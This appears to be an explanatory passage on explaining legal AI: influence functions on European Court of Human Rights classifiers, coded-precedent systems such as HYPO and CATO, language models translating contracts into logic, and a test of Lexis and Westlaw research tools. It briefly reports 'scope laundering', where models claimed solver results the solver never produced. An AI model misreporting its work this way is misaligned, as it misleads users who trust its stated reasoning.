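- ℓ(*z*) is the loss on case *z*. ∇ℓ(*z*) is its gradient, a list of slopes that shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little.
- ᵀ turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication ends in a single number.
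- H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slopes of the training loss themselves change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push from *z* into a movement of the parameters. The movement is small where the rest of the training data holds the parameters firmly in place.

All of these are measured at the finished model's parameters. Multiplying the score by −1/N, where N is the number of training cases, estimates the effect of deleting *z*.

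A toy model shows the arithmetic. Its only parameter is its estimate of how often applicants win, and the loss is half the squared distance between that estimate and the result (1 for a violation, 0 for none). Of 100 training cases, 75 ended in a violation, so the best estimate is 0.75. The new case also ends in a violation. The slope of the loss is −0.25 for the new case and for each training case with a violation, and H is 1, so the score is −0.0625. The formula predicts that deleting one of those training cases will raise the loss on the new case by 0.000625. Deleting it and retraining actually raises the loss by 0.000634.

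The minus sign gives a helpful case a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) omits it, so helpful cases score positive. Valvoda and Cotterell print the minus sign but read positive correlations as agreement with judges, so their results presumably also score helpful cases as positive.

### The types of precedent

Valvoda and Cotterell sort precedents by case outcomes. A precedent is applied if the new case came out the same way and distinguished if it came out the other way. It is positive if the Court found a violation in the earlier case and negative if it found none. They also use two lists of precedents. The cited list contains the cases named in the judgment. The much longer claimed list contains earlier cases in which applicants relied on the same articles.

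Suppose the Court finds a violation of Article 8 in a new case but no violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and degrading treatment. The table shows how an earlier case would be classified, and the correlations for the two models built on LEGAL-BERT.

| Type of precedent | Outcome of the earlier case | Simple, cited | Simple, claimed | Joint, cited | Joint, claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
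| Applied, positive | Violation of Article 8 | 0.013 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Applied, negative | No violation of Article 3 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| Distinguished, positive | Violation of Article 3 | −0.003 | −0.026 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Distinguished, negative | No violation of Article 8 | −0.002 | −0.023 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The figures are Spearman rank correlations, where zero means no relation. Valvoda and Cotterell paired every training case with every test case, about 7.6 million pairs, and ranked the pairs by influence. They then checked whether the pairs that counted as precedent ranked higher than the others.

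The model that predicted best agreed less with precedent than the model that predicted worst. The Joint model with LEGAL-BERT had the highest F1, 0.68 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed violations and false alarms), but its overall correlation with precedent was only 0.085. The Simple model with BERT had the lowest F1, 0.64, and a correlation of 0.137. Within each design, however, the better predictor also agreed slightly better with precedent, and four models are too few to establish a general rule.

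### What a correlation of 0.18 means

The highest figure for agreement with the cases that judges chose to cite is 0.013. The highest figure overall, 0.180, measures agreement with the claimed list instead.

With a correlation of 0.18, if we randomly pick one pair that counts as applied, positive precedent on the claimed list and one that does not, the first has the higher influence score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tendency is real but much too weak for a lawyer who wants to know which cases influenced a particular prediction.

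The figure of 0.013 is misleadingly low, because a yes-or-no list cannot correlate perfectly with a ranking, and the highest possible correlation falls as the "yes" entries become rarer. Valvoda and Cotterell count 2,012 cited pairs of the applied, positive type, about one in every 3,800 pairs. If the correlations cover the same pairs as those counts, even a model that ranked all the cited pairs at the top would score only 0.028. A score of 0.013 would then mean that a cited pair ranks above an uncited one about 73% of the time, slightly more often than on the claimed list. Valvoda and Cotterell observe that the correlations are larger on the claimed list, in many instances more than tenfold, but most of that difference is probably due to the claimed list's higher maximum.

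The researchers conclude that the models handle applied, positive precedent well and the other types badly, which they attribute to a lack of sophisticated legal reasoning. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. In the toy model, every training case with a violation made the model more likely to predict the new violation, and every case without one made it less likely, whatever the cases were about. By definition, applied precedents share the new case's outcome, unlike distinguished ones. A spam filter would show much the same pattern if earlier messages were grouped by whether they had the same label as the new one.

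The labels are also rough. If the Court takes its legal test from a case where the applicant lost, applies that test and finds a violation, the method labels the earlier case as distinguished, even though the Court followed it.

### Is influence the same as precedent?

Influence functions identify the training cases that most affected a prediction, which may differ from the cases cited as authority. A law student who learned about prisoners' rights from twenty textbook cases would cite *Campbell* in an exam even if she had learned more from another case. The classifiers could not have learned about authority because their training data paired facts with outcomes and left out the Court's reasoning. Even a perfect correlation between influence and citation would therefore not have shown that a model followed precedent, and a weak one is poor evidence about its legal reasoning. The method can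 still flag a problem, for example if the training cases with the most influence on a prediction about prisoners' letters all concern tax.

The scores are uncertain even as a measure of how much the model learned from each case. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks rarely reach it. Valvoda and Cotterell stopped training as soon as the loss on a separate set of cases stopped improving, which is normal practice but breaks the assumption. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that influence functions cannot separate what a model learned in its first, general training from what it learned later. LEGAL-BERT had already been trained on a great deal of legal text before it was trained on any of the 8,344 cases.

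Sindlinger and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The share of correct sentences among the ten highest-scoring reached 86% for one construction but only 30% for another, and at most 35% for facts. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, such as Paris without France. The legal equivalent would be a case with a high influence score that involves the same town or police force as the new one but raises a different legal question.

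The list of cited cases is also incomplete, as Valvoda and Cotterell acknowledge. A court may cite one leading judgment when any of twenty would support the same point. A model that relied on one of the other nineteen would be marked wrong, so the cited list may understate agreement. The claimed list may overstate it. Article 8 protects both correspondence and the home, so an eviction case can count as precedent for one about a prisoner's letters. A fairer test would ask lawyers which earlier judgments they could properly have cited in each new case.

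### Facts written after the decision

The Court already knows the result when it writes the statement of facts in its judgment. Medvedeva lists the experiment among several that rely on such facts and concludes that it does not explain new predictions. Valvoda and Cotterell concede that the facts contain superficial signs of the outcome and suggest using the parties' written arguments instead.

If the objection holds, the F1 scores overstate how well the models would forecast a pending case. The effect on the correlations is harder to guess. A judge who has *Campbell* in mind may describe the new facts in similar words, which would make the model look as if it followed *Campbell*. Or the wording may reveal the result so clearly that similar cases hardly affect the prediction. The experiment is still evidence of how the models classify finished judgments, but litigants want predictions about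 cases that are still open.

The formula also uses the outcome of the new case to calculate its loss, and a pending case has no outcome yet. One would have to use the model's own prediction instead. The experiment came closest to this when Valvoda and Cotterell chose the precedents to fit each model's predictions rather than the Court's decisions. The overall correlations then fell to between 0.007 and 0.032.

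Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, found a cruder problem in a widely used set of Strasbourg cases, where the facts sometimes name the articles the model is supposed to predict. In one case, the facts quote a national constitutional court discussing Articles 14 and 8, both correct answers. To prevent this, the researchers masked every number in the text. The quotation predates the Strasbourg judgment, so using it would not be hindsight, but a model that copies article numbers has learned very little law.

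### Newer work on legal classifiers

Most researchers still explain a classifier's predictions by pointing to the facts of the case. Pawar and colleagues built a model that weights each sentence of a case description for each statute or Convention article, and gives up to three of the most heavily weighted sentences as its explanation. When they kept only those sentences, the model made the same prediction 90.2% of the time on the Strasbourg cases. When they removed those sentences, the prediction changed only 12.2% of the time. The sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary, which Pawar and colleagues suspect is because long case descriptions repeat information. On Indian criminal cases, the prediction stayed the same 70.9% of the time in the first test and changed 43.0% of the time in the second.

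Lawyers have little use for smaller fragments. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT to detect violations and used two methods to extract the text behind its predictions. For ten cases, a legal expert read only the extracts and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. One method's extracts failed both tests in nine cases, and the other's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet the second method had the best scores for faithfulness, 0.61 and 0.78 on two measures, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random extracts.

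This study is small, with ten cases and one expert, but it supports Valvoda and Cotterell's complaint about words. Their complaint about paragraphs has less support, because when Namazov and colleagues asked another expert to mark the important text in the same cases, that expert chose whole paragraphs or long continuous passages. Lawyers evidently do point to passages in the facts as one step of an argument, but software has not been good at finding the same passages. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024), a review, reports that the paragraphs extracted in an earlier Strasbourg study matched a legal expert's choices poorly.

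Explanations can also get worse while accuracy stays about the same. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) changed the training of LEGAL-BERT to try to weaken social stereotypes. Accuracy and the differences between groups barely changed. But when they kept only the 5% of the text that SHAP scored highest and masked the rest, the predicted probability moved by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 before the change. The highlighted words had become a less faithful summary of what drove the prediction. Using random word pairs in the new training instead of meaningful ones had a similar effect. A supplier that retrains a court tool would therefore have to test its explanations again, even if its accuracy has not changed.

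In the same study, the model could process only 512 word pieces at a time, so El Kacemi and colleagues gave it the first 256 and the last 256 of each case. About 80% of the training cases were longer than that. If the decisive fact was in the middle, it was left out of the input, and no explanation method could have highlighted it.

Other researchers study influences beyond the text. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) changes a defendant's race or age in a model of court cases, measures how much the prediction changes, and compares this with the effect of legally relevant facts such as the number of prior cases. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, give their classifier the judge's identity and identify the cases in which it drives the prediction. A litigant would want to know about the judge's influence, but no court could accept the judge's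 identity as a reason for a decision.

### Have language models that write reasons taken over?

Language models that generate text have not replaced classifiers for predicting outcomes. Sójka and colleagues report that their classifier, built on the recent language model Gemma 4, predicted outcomes better than fine-tuned generative models. Pawar and colleagues' classifier also outperformed a prompted language model on the Strasbourg cases, with an average F1 of 0.763 against about 0.62, but the language model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and dated even in 2025. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases. The model predicted 77 to 82% of them correctly, while always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. None of these studies used the best systems of late 2026,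 so the classifiers' lead may not last.

An advantage of written reasons as explanations is that a lawyer can respond to them. But they may be rationalizations produced after the fact, and the company behind GPT-5.4 does not disclose the model's full internal reasoning. Outsiders cannot use influence functions on the model either, because they would need its parameters and training data.

Valvoda and Cotterell recommended a different design that requires the model to select precedents before deciding. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (2024) moved towards this design by adding a search for earlier Strasbourg cases, which improved predictions most for articles that come up rarely. A retrieved case is part of the model's input, so the removal test suggested for paragraph 48 of *Campbell* would work on it.

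## Systems that argue from coded precedents and rules

Programs that pick their precedents before they reach a result go back to the 1980s. People read earlier cases and record the legally relevant features. The program then compares a new case with the recorded ones in fixed steps. Those steps also serve as the explanation, so it accurately describes how the program reached its result. Whether the explanation is also legally sound depends on the people who recorded the features.

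### HYPO and CATO

Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987. It covers American trade-secret law, under which the owner of valuable secret information can sue a rival who got it by improper means or used it in breach of confidence. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* explains that legally similar cases can look nothing alike. Courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to the car in *MacPherson v. Buick*, because each posed a hidden danger. HYPO therefore compares cases on 13 "dimensions", such as how many outsiders the owner told or how strong the owner's security was. A typical dimension ranges from most helpful to the owner to most helpful to the rival.

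Given a new dispute, HYPO builds an argument in three steps. First, it cites the most similar precedent decided in favor of one side. Second, it responds for the other side by distinguishing that precedent and citing counterexamples. Third, it replies for the first side, either by distinguishing the counterexamples or by citing a case in which a party with the same weakness still won.

One precedent is closer to a new case than another only if it shares every dimension with the case that the other does, and at least one more. Sharing a larger number of dimensions is not enough. In a 1979 dispute over blind rivets, the owner's best precedent shared three dimensions with the new case. The rival could still answer with a precedent that shared only two, because at least one of the two was not among the three.

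Ashley later built CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaced the dimensions with 26 factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Bribing an employee favours the owner, for example, and a product that others can take apart and copy favours the rival. CATO also groups factors under broader headings, which helps a student play down a difference between cases. If the precedent involved bribery and the new case involves deception, the student can argue that the difference matters less because both are improper means.

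Factors are much easier to compare than dimensions, but they rule out some arguments. In HYPO, the parties could argue about how many outsiders were too many, but in CATO the person who codes the case decides that beforehand.

### When a precedent forces a result

With factors, one can define exactly when a precedent binds. Horty (2025), a philosopher, gives a book-length account of this in *The Logic of Precedent*. In the simplest version, a precedent forces the result of a new case if the new case

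- has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and
- has no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

W(p) and L(p) are the sets of factors in a precedent p that favor the side that won and the side that lost. W(n) and L(n) are the factors that favor those same sides in a new case n. If W(p) ⊆ W(n), the new case has every factor that favored the winner in the precedent. If L(n) ⊆ L(p), it has no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. When both conditions hold, the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, so a court could not decide it the other way without contradicting the precedent.

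Suppose a rival's engineer posed as a customer to learn the recipe for a glue. The recipe's owner kept it locked away but had shown it to two suppliers. The court ruled for the owner. Two more disputes follow, one over a paint and one over a varnish.

| Factor | Favours | Glue (precedent) | Paint | Varnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival used deception | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner took security measures | Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
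| Owner told outsiders | Rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Others could work out the recipe from the product | Rival | No | No | Yes |
| Result | | Owner won | Owner must win | Court may decide either way |

The paint case differs from the glue case only in a way that helps the owner, so a court bound by the glue case must also find for the owner. In the varnish case, any competent chemist could have worked out the recipe from a tin bought in a shop. This factor was absent from the glue case, so the rival can use it to distinguish the two.

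The varnish owner can reply with *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), a real case quoted in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023). The Alabama court noted that courts had protected trade secrets that competent competitors could easily have duplicated. If the coders recorded only two factors for *Mason*, security measures and easy copying, then it doesn't force the result either, because the varnish owner had also told outsiders. Each precedent covers only one of the rival's two points, so the court has to choose, and its choice becomes a new precedent.

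Precedents normally leave gaps like this. If CATO's 26 factors divide evenly between the sides, each side has 8,192 possible combinations, which makes about 67 million pairings. One precedent settles many pairings at once, but CATO had only 148 cases. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe ranking the legal values behind the factors as a possible remedy, but caution that those values shift over time.

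Under Horty's fuller theory, a precedent governs more cases. Suppose the judge in the glue case had said that deception alone outweighed the disclosure to suppliers. Only the deception would then have to recur for the precedent to apply. In a fourth dispute, over a dye, the rival used deception, and the owner had told outsiders and taken no security measures. The glue case would require the court to rule for the dye's owner.

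That result depends on how people set up the factors. CATO has a separate factor for the absence of security measures, which favours the rival. If the coders use it, the dye case contains a new factor for the losing side, and the rival can distinguish the glue case after all. Bench-Capon adds that Horty's earlier papers do not specify how to find the smaller set of reasons that decided a case. He suggests looking for the holding, but lawyers often disagree about what a holding is.

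### What the design guarantees

A system of this kind is designed so that its output depends on its sources, which is the hardest of the eight conditions for a good citation to check from outside. If someone deletes the glue case, the program stops reporting that the owner of the paint must win, unless another precedent requires the same result. HYPO also looks for contrary cases and tries to answer them. It cannot invent a case because it can cite only those that someone entered.

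People still have to choose the factors, decide whether a chat with two suppliers counts as telling outsiders, and remove a precedent when a higher court overrules it. HYPO measures how similar two cases are, but none of the measures that Bench-Capon lists reflects which court decided them. *Mason* is an Alabama case, so a Massachusetts judge doesn't have to follow it, but a program that looks only at factors would treat it like any local decision.

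### Adding rules, and testing the result

Trade-secret law grew mostly out of cases. Where a statute exists, it makes sense to code its rules first and use precedents for the terms it leaves undefined. Rissland and David Skalak's CABARET did this for the American home-office tax deduction. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus took a similar approach in IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), which splits a trade-secret claim into five issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the rival used improper means. IBP determines which side the factors favour on each issue and combines the answers by logical rules.

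Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP against other methods on the same coded cases. Bench-Capon reproduces the results, including these:

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 |

HYPO ranks last only if the cases it didn't answer are counted as failures. It was right in 93% of the cases it answered, and its designers never meant it to predict outcomes. A lawyer may well prefer a tool that gives no answer when the precedents support both sides.

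Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method with no legal knowledge built in, combines how often each factor goes with a win. It was almost as accurate as IBP, which suggests that much of the predictive power comes from the factors that people had coded. When a companion program had to find the factors in written case summaries itself, accuracy fell towards 70%. IBP is also partly statistical. It disregards an issue if the only factors raising it are "weak", based on how often the side they favour won, and a lawyer could not cite that win rate as authority.

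### The Article 6 tool

Collenette and colleagues coded Article 6 of the European Convention, the right to a fair trial, as a tree. The lowest points are questions for the user, such as whether the authorities prevented the defendant from seeing a lawyer. The program decides each higher point using only the points directly below it. For example, it accepts that a trial was fair and public only if the trial took a reasonable time, the court was independent and impartial, and four further conditions hold. The program prints a sentence at each point, and these sentences make up the explanation.

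The researchers tested the program on 30 previously unseen judgments, half of them violations, and its results matched the Court's in 29. Including ten older test cases, it scored 97%. The one mistake, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, came from a factor the researchers had entered wrongly, which they could trace because every step was visible. An earlier machine-learning system had scored 84% on 80 Article 6 cases. JURI Says, a system that forecasts Strasbourg cases before the Court decides them, was right only 55.9% of the time over the year to July 2022.

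The comparison makes the coded tool look better than it is, because Collenette and colleagues took its factors from finished judgments, including the Court's findings on points that parties often dispute, such as whether a trial took too long. They concede that their model gives no guidance on how to answer its questions. It also assumes no violation unless a factor points to one, which is how it got all 15 of the non-violation cases right. Although the test is good evidence that the tree combines findings correctly, it is weak evidence that the tree could forecast a pending case.

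They built a second tool to check whether an application to the Court is admissible, a stage where about 90% of applications fail. If the user answers that the applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity, the program displays the explanation that the applicant cannot bring a case and the application is therefore inadmissible. After a pilot with three lawyers, 14 lawyers tried the tool, and most agreed that its explanations justified its results. Even small user tests like this are unusual. In *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, Billi (2025) acknowledges having had no pool of lawyers or citizens to test explanations on.

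One of the 14 lawyers asked for references to the most important cases. The tool gave reasons but cited no authority for them, which is a serious omission by the standards of legal justification. Collenette and colleagues answer that one could link each condition to the clause or case it came from. This should take little extra work, because whoever wrote the condition had to read its source.

Keeping the tool up to date is harder. The tree structure helps because a change in the law affects only the relevant points in the tree, but somebody has to notice the change. The time limit for applying to the Court fell from six months to four in February 2022, but the article on the tool, dated January 2023, still gives it as six months.

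### The cost of coding by hand

HYPO had 33 cases, about as many as one could expect from a doctoral project in the 1980s. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that the early hybrids explained their results impressively but never became practical, because people had to enter the facts of every case by hand. Coding the rules also takes time and money. Direct File, the American tax authority's system for filing returns online, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build.

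Branting's solution is to train software to find the factors. In a system for disputes over internet domain names, separate models detect 46 factual features in the text, such as whether the domain name contains the complainant's whole trademark. A second stage predicts the decision from those features, so the explanation can refer to facts a litigant understands. People still have to prepare the training examples. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe two studies in which people marked up judgments to fit a model of this kind in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*. Twenty-seven law students marked up one such dataset of 695 cases.

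### Letting a language model translate

A language model can turn legal text into formal rules, or the facts of a case into factors, without special training. A solver, which is a program that applies logic mechanically, then draws the conclusion. It therefore makes no errors of reasoning, but it works only from what the language model gives it.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested this approach on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each item paired a clause with a statement, and the system had to decide whether the clause entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open. Five language models translated both into formal logic. The solver, Z3, checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If the clause and the opposite of the statement cannot both be true, the clause entails the statement. For comparison, each model also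 answered from the plain text and judged its own formulas without the solver.

| Language model | Model reads plain text | Model judges the formulas | Solver judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

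Always answering "open" would have scored 48%, more than the solver scored with two of the models. The low scores came from faulty translations into code. After three attempts at repair, the share of code that was still unusable ranged from none of Claude's to 28.7% of Llama's. Other translations ran but contained premises that the models had made up. For a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request, one translation added permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the contract.

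Wang and colleagues also found what they call scope laundering. When asked to classify each item by running the formulas, the models often reported a result that the Z3 solver did not produce. This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen (28.6% excluding unusable code). The problem is easy to miss because all five models scored higher this way than the solver did. A reader who sees formulas and a correct answer cannot tell that the formulas are a post-rationalization and did not produce the answer.

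Some of the difficulty comes from the law. When the researchers relabelled 400 items by strict logic, 71 changed from "entailed" to "open". For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would readily infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement. In strict logic, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or open.

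Stronger models are much better at translating legal text into code, at least where the text is orderly. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into code. GPT-6's first attempt calculated 95% of the test returns correctly, compared with 52.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for a small open model. The researchers then compared the code's results line by line with other completed returns and had the model rewrite whatever was wrong, after which GPT-6's code got every test return right. When GPT-6 worked out the returns without writing code, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search.

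This is strong evidence for the method, but tax forms are an easy case because the tax authority has already turned the statute into numbered steps, and completed returns provide an answer key for each line. There is no answer key for a legal term like "reasonable cause". Even for tax, Han and colleagues note that matching a set of examples does not prove the code correct for every taxpayer.

Without such a key, errors can go unnoticed. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four attempts to turn legal statements into code using a model from January 2024. Three of the results contained errors that triggered no warning when the code ran, and the researchers discovered them only while writing the paper. The model also left out time unless the researchers insisted on it, which is a problem in law because rules have starting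 dates. The researchers accept that newer models will make fewer such mistakes, but plausible code still needs checking.

The facts of a case must also be translated into terms the code can use. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) covers a Dutch rule that allows certain transactions to be undone if they harmed an insolvent debtor's creditors. The rule is written in fixed code, and a language model reads the case and records whether each legal criterion is met. In one of ten test cases, all three models marked the debtor's knowledge of the harm as unproven, so the code reached the wrong verdict. The Article 6 tool had failed in the same way in *Karanović*, but there a person had misread the case.

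### Has the opaque step only moved?

Nobody can see why the models thought the Dutch debtor's knowledge was unproven, just as nobody can see why a classifier predicts a violation. But the models now produce a finding that people can dispute. The creditors' lawyer can produce an email in which the debtor discussed the harm, correct that one entry and run the code again. The printout also accurately records the solver's part of the procedure, and EU data protection law can require an account of the procedure actually applied.

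A mistake in translating the rules into code affects every case that depends on it, while a misread fact affects only one. Few judges could spot such a mistake by reading Z3 formulas. It therefore seems sensible to have lawyers and programmers check the rules thoroughly once, and to have a person confirm the language model's proposed findings of fact in each case. This work limits how widely such systems can be used. Linna and Linna think hybrids excel in well-defined areas, such as applying sentencing guidelines or working out which of two laws takes priority, but struggle with legal reasoning in general unless people write a great many rules.

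Wang and colleagues suggest a way to limit the time a lawyer has to spend. When the solver returns "open", it can also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, and a lawyer then accepts or rejects them. For the clause about using information, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Other assumptions will be much harder to judge. If the question is whether an anonymous tip gives prison staff reasonable cause to open a solicitor's letter, a lawyer who accepts the assumption that it does is deciding the case.

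## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw research tools

HYPO could cite only the 33 cases its makers had coded by hand. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research with vast databases of cases and statutes. Since late 2023 both have sold tools in which a language model answers a lawyer's question from those databases and cites its sources. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "hallucination-free", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the products on sale in spring 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers.

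### How retrieval-augmented generation works

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. A typical system works like this:

1. It turns the lawyer's question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It compares that list with the embeddings of the documents in its database and picks out the closest matches, often with the help of an ordinary keyword search.
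3. It filters the matches and extracts the passages that look most useful.
4. It gives those passages to the language model together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

A language model without search relies on its training, so if you ask it for the year of an obscure case, it may produce a believable year that is wrong. Retrieval puts the case record in the model's input.

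Retrieval works well for many factual questions but less well for legal ones. The search ranks documents mostly by how closely their text resembles the question, so a top-ranked passage may come from another state, predate a change in the law, or deal with a special exception. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can get the answer wrong. If a general rule appeared thousands of times in its training data and the exception appears in only one retrieved passage, the model may still apply the general rule.

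Some legal questions have no settled answer, either because no court has decided the point or because courts in different regions disagree. The search still returns the passages that best match the question, and the model can write a confident paragraph from them. Judges also restate the losing side's argument, the lower court's ruling and earlier cases before giving their decision, so a passage taken from an opinion may state a rule that the judge goes on to reject.

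Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge, probably because the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. The answer was wrong even though the citation linked to a real case, as LexisNexis had promised.

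### Correctness and groundedness

To catch failures like that one, Magesh and colleagues graded each answer for correctness, meaning whether it was true. They then graded the correct answers for groundedness, meaning whether the citations supported the answer. The table shows how both scales apply to answers about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015).

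| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

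Computer scientists usually count an answer as grounded if it is faithful to the documents the search retrieved, even if those were the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues also required the source to govern the question. They would count an accurate summary of a Texas case as misgrounded if the lawyer asked about Ohio law. Their scale therefore covers several of the eight conditions for a good citation, including that the source exists, supports the claim, is still good law and has authority in the right court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also look at the authorities an answer leaves out.

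Under the test's grading rules, an answer that covers only part of the question counts as correct, but one false statement makes the whole answer incorrect.

### 202 questions

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, recording the questions and the plan before the test so that they could not later select the questions the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice materials. Another 70 concerned law that differs by place or has changed over time, such as a disagreement between regional appeal courts or a precedent that a court had since overruled. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

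People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

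The last column is calculated from the others and matters most for Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches guides written by the company's own lawyers instead of cases and statutes. Its hallucination rate is as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to include a false statement, so length may explain part of the gap between their error rates. The gap is too wide to be due to random sampling, since the margin of error with 202 questions is only five to seven percentage points either way.

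All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without any search. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to give definite answers more often.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28% (a hallucination can have more than one cause). For Westlaw's tool the figures were 20% and 61%, so its search often found the right material and the model then misread it. For example, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. Another answer said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by a company that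 was a party to the case. A third said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the United States Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving a citation for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first, then looked for citations and left out any case that Westlaw had marked with a red flag as no longer good law. If they are right, the tool's citations were post-rationalizations, and the search for them left out the case whose red flag would have warned the lawyer.

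### An answer that relied on an overruled case

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Courts now apply rational basis review, under which an abortion law stands if the legislature could have had a legitimate reason for it. Yet Lexis+ AI, which went on sale more than a year after *Dobbs*, answered that the undue burden standard applied, citing a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

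That citation would pass most checks. *Reynolds* is a real case, the reference identifies it correctly, and a lawyer who opened it would find the *Casey* standard described there. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's service for tracking how later courts have treated a case showed a positive symbol beside it.

The answer fails the fourth condition, that the source was good law on the relevant date, because the cited case, *Reynolds*, took its rule from *Casey*, which was no longer good law. Software that checks only the status of the cited case will miss the error. Catching it requires tracing the rule to its original case and checking that case too.

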